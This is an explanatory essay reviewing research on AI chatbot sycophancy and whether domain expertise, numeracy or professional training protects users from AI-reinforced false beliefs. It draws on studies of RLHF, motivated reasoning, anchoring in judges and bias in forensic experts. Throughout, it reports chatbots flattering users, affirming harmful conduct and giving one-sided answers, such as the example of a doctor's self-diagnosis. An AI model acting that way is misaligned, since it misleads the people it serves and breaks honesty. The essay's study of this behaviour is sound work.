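# Does Domain Expertise Protect Users from AI-Reinforced False Beliefs?

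## What does the question mean, and why would expertise be expected to help?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often agree with users even when the users are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. It can lead to an AI-reinforced false belief, which is a false belief that someone already holds or leans towards, and holds more firmly after an AI system supports it. People commonly assume that domain expertise, meaning trained knowledge and skill in a field such as medicine or law, protects against this, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer that a layperson would accept. A company that assumes this may decide that its chatbot need not challenge doctors as much as other users.

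Suppose a doctor has felt tired for months, has put on weight and is always cold. She concludes that her thyroid is underactive, describes the symptoms to a chatbot and asks it to confirm the diagnosis. The chatbot calls her reasoning sound and adds two more symptoms that fit. Everything it says is true, but it leaves out anaemia, depression and sleep apnoea, which cause some of the same complaints, and the blood test that would settle the matter. She ends the conversation more confident, though she has learned nothing new about her own body. She knows the missing alternatives and would list them for a patient, but we need evidence to know whether she would list them for herself after a fluent answer has agreed with her.

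### Why chatbots agree

Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot is likely to give an affirming reply whether a user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. They attribute this partly to training. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually refine it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers the way those people would. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, those answers score higher and the chatbot learns to give more of them.

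In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training increases sycophancy, which they measure as the rate at which a model endorses a false belief that the user's message reveals. In their idealised version of training, each answer's old probability is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. The results are then rescaled to sum to one. Endorsement of a false belief rises exactly when the average value of e^(βr) is larger for endorsing answers than for correcting ones. When β is small, this condition reduces to endorsing answers having a higher average score.

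Suppose, for illustration, that a model endorses a certain false belief in 30% of its answers before this stage, every endorsement scores one point above every correction, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 2.7, and the rate rises to 54%. If the model had endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, the same bias would raise the rate to just under 3%. Biased scores therefore raise the endorsement rate most where the model's answers were already divided. Consistent with this, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that seven models affirmed a false statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses when the user kept repeating it. Experts probably bring chatbots fewer clearly false claims and more open judgement calls, where a model has more room to agree with them.

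It is less clear how strongly human raters favour agreement. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found sycophancy in five leading assistants and a measurable tendency in human preference data to favour answers that match the user's views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, graded three such datasets and recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the dataset with the widest gap, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the dataset with the narrowest gap, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement was on valid claims. On invalid claims about morality and personal disputes, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing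 models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters from five countries in another dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Approval does cause sycophancy, but inconsistently, and it isn't the only cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. A chatbot that stores facts about its users may therefore agree too readily for reasons that arise after training.

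### What agreement does to people

The best-known measurements come from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The team tested 11 models on three kinds of prompt: 3,027 requests for everyday advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful conduct such as lying or forging a signature. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

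The 49% is a gap in percentage points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the underlying figures for the advice questions in an earlier preprint of the paper. Among replies that took an explicit side, people sided with the asker in 39% and the models in about 87%. But 57% to 86% of the models' replies, depending on the model, took no explicit side, and the team excluded these because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them.

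Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested the effects of affirmation. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between the affirming and critical conditions on seven-point scales, with the percentage change in brackets.

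| Experiment by Cheng and colleagues | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. They trusted replies less when these were labelled as AI-written, but the label did not weaken the replies' effect on their judgement.

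These effects are large for a single conversation, but they come from comparing two opposite chatbots. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. There was no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The disputes also had no answer that a professional could look up.

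Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) included a baseline in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans in the first experiment talked about gun control with ordinary GPT-4o, a version told to validate them or a version told to question them, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the questioning one reduced extremity by 2.28 points. The ordinary chatbot had no significant effect on extremity.

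Rathje and colleagues also report that people were more likely to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a validating chatbot. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. A third experiment, with 1,183 people, gave some participants chatbots that supplied facts and others chatbots that only validated or disagreed, to separate the effects of information from those of flattery. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, and validation drove the enjoyment. This matters for the example of the doctor and her thyroid, because a list of true and relevant facts that all point one way contains no error for an expert to catch.

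In an economics experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people each complete ten decision tasks from a pool of 30, covering matters such as investment, forecasting and sharing money. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. But people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they had not. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted the reverse. A chatbot prompted to be more flattering weakened the convergence, but still did not leave people further apart than having no chat.

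Together, the experiments show that a chatbot told to validate people can harden their views, but they give much less reason to think that ordinary chatbots do so on average. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users pick up useful information from slanted advice and allow for the slant. However, a mild leaning in an unfamiliar economic game is easier to give up than a worry about one's own health or a theory one has spent years on. The question about experts is worth asking because of these more personal beliefs.

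### Three kinds of sophistication

A "sophisticated user" can mean someone with domain expertise, AI literacy or general reasoning ability. The doctor's knowledge of thyroid disease is domain expertise. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail, such as knowing that training can reward agreeable answers. General reasoning ability is skill in handling evidence and argument on any subject. A machine-learning engineer with the same symptoms may understand the chatbot thoroughly but not know which blood test to ask for, and an excellent cardiologist may never have heard of RLHF.

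Medical knowledge, AI literacy and good reasoning would each have to help the doctor in a different way. Medical knowledge lets her see what the answer left out. AI literacy gives her a reason to discount the chatbot's agreement. Good reasoning might help her recognize that a reply built from her own description adds little independent support, although United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even an ideally rational user. Evidence about one of the three does not necessarily apply to the others. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, and their results held after they controlled for personality, demographics and familiarity with AI. But they measured AI knowledge by how many AI models a participant had heard of, according to their preprint, and their list of participant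 traits does not include professional expertise.

### The case for expecting protection

There are good reasons to expect experts to do better than other users. Within their field, they start with fewer false beliefs, so a chatbot that agrees with them is more often correct. They can also give it precise information and check its answers against what they know independently. If ordinary users can extract the useful part of slanted advice, experts ought to be better at it. Requarth (2026) argues against relying on expertise in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, but grants that a neuroscientist reading AI comments on a grant proposal can presumably tell when the science is wrong.

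That advantage can protect someone from a false belief she already leans towards only if five conditions hold, and each can be checked against evidence.

1. The expert has the relevant knowledge. Professional titles cover a lot of ground, and an orthopaedic surgeon may remember little about hormones from medical school.

2. She uses the knowledge to check the belief. Motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to reach, could instead turn her training into a supply of better arguments for the diagnosis she has already made.

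3. She is working inside her field. A doctor assessing a stranger's thyroid clearly is, and a doctor assessing a theory of physics clearly isn't. Her own symptoms are an awkward case, because the subject is familiar while her position, as the patient, is not.

4. Her judgement is unimpaired. Tiredness and fear can cloud it, and some illnesses go further. Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own illness or deficit, caused by the condition itself, so a psychiatrist could know the signs of mania by heart and fail to see them in himself.

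5. She meets at least as much resistance from the model as other people do. If a chatbot gives way sooner to someone who writes like a doctor, her knowledge has to make up the difference before it leaves her any safer than a layperson.

Checking also depends on noticing when it is needed. This requires metacognition, the monitoring and judging of one's own thinking, including how likely one is to be right. Requarth's main objection concerns this ability. He describes a senior colleague who takes AI feedback on her grant proposals and does not worry about its influence, because her mind is "active" while she reads. She may well reject every bad suggestion, but noticing that the comments have changed which problems seem worth thinking about is a separate skill, and Requarth doubts that it comes with scientific training. His doubt is reasonable, but it rests on studies of related questions.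 As he acknowledges, nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing.

Longer studies of the general public exist. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed a representative American sample for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, but they examined close relationships rather than professional beliefs. Evidence about experts has to be pieced together from research on how knowledgeable people reason, how professionals make judgments, how doctors handle their own illnesses and how specialists respond when a machine is wrong.

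## Does greater knowledge or reasoning ability reduce motivated reasoning?

The doctor's medical knowledge could plausibly weaken or strengthen her motivated reasoning about her thyroid. People who understand evidence well might find it harder to ignore, or they might be better at explaining it away.

Psychologists have tested this mainly on members of the American public, using political questions. The experiments did not involve chatbots or ask people to make judgements within their own profession, so they provide only indirect evidence about expert users. They do, however, test the general assumption that better reasoners are less biased.

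### The skin-cream and gun-control experiment

The best-known test is by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They measured the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability to work with numbers and their readiness to do so carefully. Each participant read about a fictional study and had to say what its results showed. In one version, researchers gave some patients a new skin cream and others none, then counted how many rashes had got better or worse after two weeks.

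| Patients | Rash got worse | Rash got better | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 25% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 16% |

Participants saw only the four counts and had to work out the proportions themselves. The cream helped, because a larger share of people got better with it than without it. But the researchers chose numbers that would make the cream look harmful to anyone who took either of two shortcuts. One is to look only at the cream users, of whom 223 got worse and 75 got better. The other is to look only at the patients who got worse, of whom 223 used the cream and 107 did not.

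The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same counts showed the cream making rashes worse. Other participants saw the counts labeled as results from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The headings showed the ban reducing crime in one version and increasing it in the other. The arithmetic was the same in all four versions.

The problem was hard, and 59% of participants got it wrong. In the skin-cream versions, more numerate participants did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. Only 48% of those in the top half of the numeracy scale were right, compared with 75% of those in the top tenth. In the gun-control versions, only 57% of the top tenth were right, and who got it wrong depended on their politics.

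Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who answered three numeracy questions correctly with people who answered seven correctly. Among the less numerate, partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their side than when it suited the other. The gap was 45 points among the more numerate. This 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could have been quite small.

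The gap widened because numerate people did better on welcome data, not because they did worse on unwelcome data. When the right answer suited them, numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely to find it than less numerate conservatives, and the difference among liberals was 32 points. When the right answer was unwelcome, the differences were only 3 and 11 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

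Kahan and colleagues explain this by arguing that numerate people tend to rely on the shortcuts when they like the answer. Suppose a numerate liberal glances at the table and it seems to show that the ban increased crime. She dislikes that answer, so she works out the proportions and finds that the ban reduced crime. If the headings are swapped, her first glance suggests that the ban reduced crime. She likes that answer and stops without working out the proportions.

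On this account, people use their skill mainly to check conclusions they don't want. The doctor's expertise would then give her little protection, because a sycophantic chatbot offers a conclusion she does want, so she has no reason to check it. But Kahan and colleagues expect the effect only where people's answers to a factual question signal which group they belong to, which they think is rare. For example, Americans are not politically divided over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. A voter who is wrong about gun control suffers almost no harm from the error but may lose friends by disagreeing with their group. A wrong diagnosis would harm the doctor's health, and no group expects her to believe she has thyroid disease. A scientist defending the theory that made her reputation is closer to the situation they describe.

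### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the wider gap among numerate people. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one independent team that reproduced it, in Australia, six that did not, and three that got mixed results. One of those three, Persson and colleagues, tested 3,000 people in 2021. They found no general tendency for numeracy to strengthen the effect of politics, according to Yu and Opfer (2024) in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*.

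One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), analysed answers from 1,114 people to similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. The pandemic had divided the parties, but Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly on any of the problems, so there was no partisan gap for numeracy to widen.

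Kahan and his co-authors objected that some of the failed replications used small samples of people who were easy to recruit, and that detecting the effect requires a large sample of typical Americans. To meet this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original authors confirmed that the panel was suitable. They showed participants the numbers from the original study, presented as results about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

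People were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy did not widen this gap. The same increase in numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by 11.1 points when the answer was welcome and by 11.0 points when it was unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was 19.2 points among the less numerate half and 1.9 points among the more numerate half. This was the reverse of the original pattern, but it was not statistically significant. The result for taxation was closest to the original pattern, but it was not significant either.

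This replication deserves more weight than the original experiment because it had twice as many participants, covered five topics and used a preregistered analysis plan. It undermines the claim that ability makes people read evidence in a more partisan way, but it gives little support to the claim that ability makes them impartial. More numerate people were right more often whichever side the data supported. But across the five topics, they were still more likely to be right when the answer suited them, by about as much as less numerate people were.

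Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, also failed to reproduce the original effect, although their participants did show motivated reasoning in general. When participants had to consider competing interpretations of the numbers before answering, highly numerate people were more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. A guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether the study was a convincing replication, but that dispute matters less for the finding about competing interpretations.

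If this holds up, numerate people can recognise a good argument against their own view but don't reliably think of one unprompted. The doctor might well likewise accept anaemia as a possibility if the chatbot raised it, but never think of it while the chatbot lists more signs of thyroid disease. Her knowledge would then help her more if the chatbot offered alternatives than if it only agreed with her.

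### Wanting a conclusion or already believing it

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments often cannot establish that people who read evidence in their own side's favour do so because they are motivated to. In one common design, researchers describe the same study to everyone but switch its result, so that some people like the outcome and others don't. The switch also changes how believable the outcome seems to them. In another design, researchers attribute the same message to a friendly or a hostile political party, which can change more than how much people want the message to be true. In both designs, the experimenter can't tell whether people's judgements were affected by what they wanted to be true or by something else that changed at the same time.

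A small example shows how this could produce the gun-control result. Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that handgun bans reduce crime, and Ben thinks there is an 80% chance that they increase it. Neither cares who is right. Both know that when they glance at a table like the one above, they read it correctly 70% of the time. They glance at the same table, and to both it looks as though the ban increased crime.

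If they saw 100 such tables, Anna would expect 80 to show that bans reduce crime, and she would misread 24 of those as showing an increase. She would expect the other 20 to show an increase, and would read 14 of them correctly. Only 14 of the 38 tables that looked to her like an increase would show one, so she should give her first impression a 37% chance of being right. Ben would expect 80 tables to show an increase and would read 56 of them correctly. He would also misread 6 of the other 20 as showing an increase. He would therefore be right about 56 of 62 tables that looked to him like an increase, so he should give the same first impression a 90% chance of being right.

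Anna therefore has a good reason to do the arithmetic, while Ben has very little. If the table shows a decrease, Anna will probably discover this and Ben probably won't. If the researchers swap the headings, Ben becomes the one who checks. Each catches the mistake when the correct answer fits their existing view, which would look like motivated reasoning even though neither wanted a particular answer. Numeracy would also widen the gap between them, because checking helps only people who can do the arithmetic.

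There is some evidence that prior beliefs do matter. Kahan and colleagues unexpectedly found that a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the data showed the ban increasing crime than when the data showed it decreasing crime. They suggest that many people across the political spectrum already expected such a ban to fail.

Yu and Opfer tested the idea more directly with 1,000 Americans recruited online. Numeracy did not significantly strengthen the effect of political identity. But when they grouped participants by their prior beliefs about the specific question, numeracy helped more if the data confirmed those beliefs. This was true even for the skin cream, which is unrelated to political identity but which many participants already had expectations about.

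That result is weaker than it sounds because Yu and Opfer had not planned the analysis in advance, and their participants were right only 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. On the skin-cream problem, participants were right more often when the data contradicted their expectations (61%) than when the data confirmed them (37%), which neither explanation predicts. A simpler finding from the same experiment is easier to trust. Participants were right 56% of the time when they saw the numbers as shaded lines of equal length and 43% when they saw a table, and the improvement was about the same for political and neutral questions.

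Prior beliefs probably don't explain the whole effect of political identity, however. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for participants' prior beliefs, the effect fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Surveys measure beliefs imperfectly, so some of the remaining effect could still be due to beliefs rather than wishes, but the small drop suggests that people's loyalties have some influence of their own.

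Glüer and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, argue that Kahan's mechanism involves a motivation to reason, which is different from motivated reasoning. A numerate liberal who dislikes her first impression is motivated to do the calculation, but she then does it correctly. Her wishes affect when she thinks hard, but the thinking may still be sound. Someone could therefore inspect every step of an expert's reasoning, find no error, and still miss the problem, which is that she checked one conclusion and accepted another without checking it.

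For the doctor, prior belief and motivation may lead to the same mistake. If she is already 90% sure that her thyroid is underactive, the chatbot's agreement will not surprise her, and she will see little reason to check it. She may also not check it if she would much rather have thyroid disease than depression. Showing her a normal blood test should change her mind if she only thinks the diagnosis is likely, but if she needs it to be true, she may look for faults in the test. Within her field, an expert's prior beliefs are usually better founded than a layperson's, so relying on them will more often lead her to the truth.

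### Education and political knowledge

Numeracy is only one kind of ability, and a doctor's advantage is largely knowledge. Kahan and colleagues cite several surveys in which political disagreement on issues such as climate change and nuclear power was wider among people with more education, scientific knowledge or numeracy. If learning alone brought people closer to the evidence, people who had learned more should agree more.

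The surveys cannot show why they don't. Educated partisans may be better at defending their side's position, or they may know better what that position is. They may also trust different experts and have read different things. Because researchers tend to study the most divisive issues, the surveys reveal little about how education affects beliefs on the many uncontroversial scientific questions. Kahan and colleagues themselves expect greater understanding to produce better-informed views on those.

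Research on political knowledge has a similar history. The 2025 review *From political to democratic sophistication* describes politically sophisticated people as especially likely to engage in motivated reasoning and to end up with polarised attitudes and false beliefs, citing work by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, among others. But it also lists things that can counteract the bias, including scientific curiosity, mixed feelings about an issue and the wish to be a good citizen. People may have or lack these at any level of knowledge.

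Even sophisticated partisans may be easier to persuade than this literature implies. In the essay *The Fairest Test*, a researcher who learned the Taber and Lodge approach describes later studies of misinformation about Covid-19 in the United States and abroad. To the researcher's surprise, people often moved their beliefs towards the evidence, even if they were sceptics. The studies tested whether people respond to evidence at all, not whether knowledgeable people respond less. They do count against the idea that people with strong views usually find reasons to reject whatever they are told.

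Having more information and thinking harder can also have different effects. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) ran two large experiments on party cues, which are signals of where a political party stands on a policy. Giving people information about the policy made them rely less on the cues, but getting them to think harder did not. This is partly encouraging for experts, who have relevant information that other users lack. But it also suggests that telling an expert to think carefully about a chatbot's answer may achieve little if all the facts in front of her support the same conclusion.

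### Seeing bias in oneself

People tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In political arguments, for example, both sides often believe that they are following the evidence and that their opponents are rationalising. The blind spot makes it harder for an expert to notice that she is favouring her own conclusion and correct for it, perhaps by asking a colleague or ordering a test.

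The numeracy experiments help explain how capable people could miss their own bias. A numerate person who accepts a welcome first impression hasn't knowingly ignored anything, because she never did the calculation that would have exposed the error. If she instead overturns an unwelcome impression, she remembers working carefully and getting the right answer. She could feel objective in both cases. This is an inference, because the experiments measured whether people read the table correctly, not how biased they thought they were.

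Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments made a related mistake when they saw the validating chatbots as unbiased. A user who mistakes agreement for neutrality has little reason to doubt either the chatbot or herself. However, that result describes people in general, and researchers would need to compare more and less knowledgeable users to show whether knowledge makes the mistake less common.

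Numeracy clearly helps people find the correct answer to neutral questions, and in the best replication it helped just as much on political ones. Ability may also help people defend an answer they prefer, but the evidence that it makes them more biased overall is weak. A company could therefore reasonably expect its more capable users to hold fewer false beliefs, but it would have much less reason to expect them to look for flaws in an answer they hoped for.

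## Are professionals less biased when they judge within their own field?

Besides a general skill like numeracy, the doctor has years of practice at one kind of decision. That practice may have taught her what to look for in a patient and what to ignore. To test whether such practice protects against bias, researchers have given professionals a problem from their own work and changed a detail that should not affect the answer. None of these experiments involved a chatbot, and the participants had little personal stake in the outcome. But the experiments are more relevant to expert users than the numeracy experiments are, because the participants were working within their own field.

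### Judges and politically charged cases

The best evidence for protection comes from an experiment by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), in which 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public decided two invented cases. In one, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve on the Mexican border, where the law prohibited leaving junk or debris. Half of the participants read that the defendants were aid workers providing water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who were building a fence to keep such people out and planned to drink the water themselves. The legal question was whether the containers counted as junk or debris, which doesn't depend on who left them.

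In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre and said he hadn't known this was illegal. Participants had to decide whether the wording of the law made his ignorance a defence. Some read that the centre offered information about abortion services, and others that it was religious and counselled women on alternatives to abortion.

Participants also answered four questions about their values, such as whether society would be better off with a more equal distribution of wealth. These values strongly affected how members of the public ruled in the desert case. Among those who favoured social hierarchy and self-reliance, 77% ruled against the aid workers but 41% against the construction workers. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers.

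The table shows how much more likely each group was to find a violation when that ruling suited their values than when it went against their values. The figures are estimates averaged over the two cases.

| Group tested by Kahan and colleagues | Participants | Difference (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 800 | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 284 | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 | ±14 |
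| Judges | 253 | −5 | ±12 |

Judges and lawyers showed no detectable bias, although a small one could have gone unnoticed. The judges' result was 20 times more probable if their values had no effect than if the effect was ten points, but only 2.7 times more probable than if it was five points. The lawyers' result was equally consistent with no effect and a five-point effect. The law students' bias fell between that of the lawyers and the public, as expected if training reduces bias gradually, but their result was too uncertain to distinguish them from the public.

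This protection did not extend beyond legal questions. When the same participants rated the seriousness of risks such as global warming, nuclear power and legal marijuana, judges and lawyers disagreed along the same lines as everyone else. Weaker political views are therefore unlikely to explain why judges did well on the legal cases. General reasoning ability is not a good explanation either. An earlier sample of about 250 state judges averaged 1.23 on a short test of reflective thinking, compared with about 0.65 for the public, but the judges in this study still disagreed about global warming.

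Kahan and colleagues explain the result with what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". Someone who has dealt with many disputes over unclear laws learns to recognise what type of dispute a new one is, and therefore which details matter. Kahan and colleagues compare this with medical diagnosis, where a doctor who can't match a patient's symptoms to diseases she has learned to recognise may not know which evidence to collect. The wording of both laws in the study could support either ruling, and the public split almost evenly on the police officer. But at least 82% of the lawyers on each side of the abortion divide ruled against him, whichever centre he had helped.

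This is encouraging for the doctor in the thyroid example, but lawyers learn to disregard the kind of detail the experimenters added. A sycophantic chatbot instead adds details that doctors learn to take seriously, and recognising that a symptom is relevant doesn't help her notice that the chatbot's list is one-sided.

Training may also reduce bias less where a profession has not agreed on what should count in a judgment. Kahan and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci, in which judges' politics did not affect whether they would admit studies of the death penalty's deterrent effect as evidence, but did affect whether they thought the penalty was constitutional. Kahan and colleagues reasonably reply that constitutional questions legitimately involve values, so the second result doesn't prove bias. But an expert who asks a chatbot about her own new theory is often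 in a similar position, because her field has no settled answer and her preferences can more easily influence her judgment.

### Numbers that should not matter

Professionals have done much worse in experiments on anchoring, the tendency for a numerical judgement to move towards a number the person has just seen or heard. Unlike motivated reasoning, anchoring doesn't require wanting a particular answer. A judge who wishes the defendant no harm may still give a longer sentence after hearing "nine months" than after hearing "three months".

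The most famous example is *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of this research, describes the experiment. The team gave German judges and prosecutors, who had an average of 13 years' experience, the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The participants then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, then chose a sentence. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* gives average sentences of about four months after the low demand and about six after the high one.

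In another experiment, participants set the sentencing demand themselves by rolling dice that the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine. Although 79% said the number was irrelevant to their decision, those with the higher number gave longer sentences. Englich describes the participants as junior lawyers with some early experience of criminal cases, but popular accounts sometimes overstate their seniority. In a passage reproduced on Quotewise, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes them as judges with more than 15 years on the bench.

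In studies by Englich's team, anchoring biased experienced judges as much as junior lawyers. The only difference Englich reports is that the judges felt much more certain of their judgements, so their calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, was probably worse.

In a further experiment, participants who had seen a high demand thought of incriminating arguments more easily than those who had seen a low one, which suggests how the number influences the sentence. A judge who asks herself whether nine months is right will look for reasons why it might be, such as the woman's eleven earlier thefts, and those reasons are still fresh in her mind when she chooses the sentence. The doctor could make a similar mistake without preferring any diagnosis, if reading about thyroid symptoms makes them easier to recall than the signs of anaemia. The experiment dealt with prison terms rather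 than diagnoses, so extending its result to the doctor is only plausible.

Later research supports anchoring in general more strongly than it supports the dice result. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average effect even after adjusting for publication bias. But the effect was smaller or absent when the number was random, as in the dice experiment. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) combined 29 studies of legal decisions with 8,549 participants. In studies with a control group, anchors moved judgements by an average of 0.58 standard deviations. The team found some signs of publication bias and preliminary evidence that legal expertise influences the size of the effect.

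Many participants in legal experiments are students, but *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Guthrie, Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2015) tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries and found that misleading numbers affected their decisions too.

Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) point out in *Combined Anchoring* that many earlier experiments made participants say whether the number was too high or too low before they chose a sentence. Real judges don't have to do this, and the anchoring effect can disappear without it. Imhoff and Nickolaus left out this step and gave 475 advanced German law students a detailed manslaughter file. The prosecution asked for either 8 years and 9 months or 12 years and 9 months, and the defence for either 2 years and 3 months or 6 years and 3 months. Both demands influenced the sentences, and their order made no difference.

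The researchers acknowledge that a judge who moves towards a prosecutor's demand may not be making a mistake, because the demand contains information about how serious the case is. Similarly, a chatbot's suggestion is often sensible, so an expert who gives it some weight isn't necessarily being irrational. But she will find it hard to tell whether she gave it too much.

A listing price can bias estate agents when they value a house. In a 1987 experiment, Northcraft and Neale asked agents to value a property and gave them different listing prices. Lin (2015), in *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, reports that the agents had nine years' experience on average and that the listing price alone could influence their estimates. According to Requarth, it influenced agents' estimates as much as undergraduates'. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*,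 found an anchoring index of 67% for agents, which means that adding $10,000 to the listing price would raise their estimates by about $6,700.

### Experts with a client

The doctor hopes for a particular answer, so the most relevant experiments are those in which professionals had a reason to favour one answer. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assess offenders for the courts. Their ethical codes require objectivity, but the prosecution or the defence usually hires them.

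In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic experts to review case files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Big Think reports that all of them scored the same four offenders, using a standard psychopathy checklist and a tool for predicting whether a sex offender will commit another sexual offence.

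Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the gap between the sides reached 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means about 80% of prosecution experts would rate the offender as riskier than the average defence expert did. The researchers decided which side each expert would believe they were on, so the gap can't be explained by lawyers choosing experts who already lean their way, as they may in a real trial.

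The experiment doesn't show why the experts favoured their own side. They may have felt loyal to it, hoped for more work or looked first for evidence that would help the client. Murrie and colleagues claim only that some of the experts were biased. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises later research suggesting that experts are more likely to take sides when the evidence has weaknesses, perhaps because defence experts focus on those weaknesses.

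The forensic experts were working well within their field and used instruments designed to make scoring consistent. If professional training were enough to keep people impartial, the experts should have agreed with each other about as well as the judges did. Their role probably explains part of the difference. Judges are supposed to favour nobody, and those in Kahan's experiment had no client. The doctor assessing her own symptoms is more like the hired expert, because she is both the professional and the person who wants a particular result.

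She may even be more vulnerable than the forensic experts were. They had no personal connection to the offenders, and a single paid assignment was enough to bias them. Someone who fears depression, or who has spent ten years on a theory, has a much stronger reason to favor one conclusion. But she also has more to lose from being wrong than an expert whose mistake affects a stranger, and this might make her more careful. We can't tell from Murrie and colleagues' experiment which matters more.

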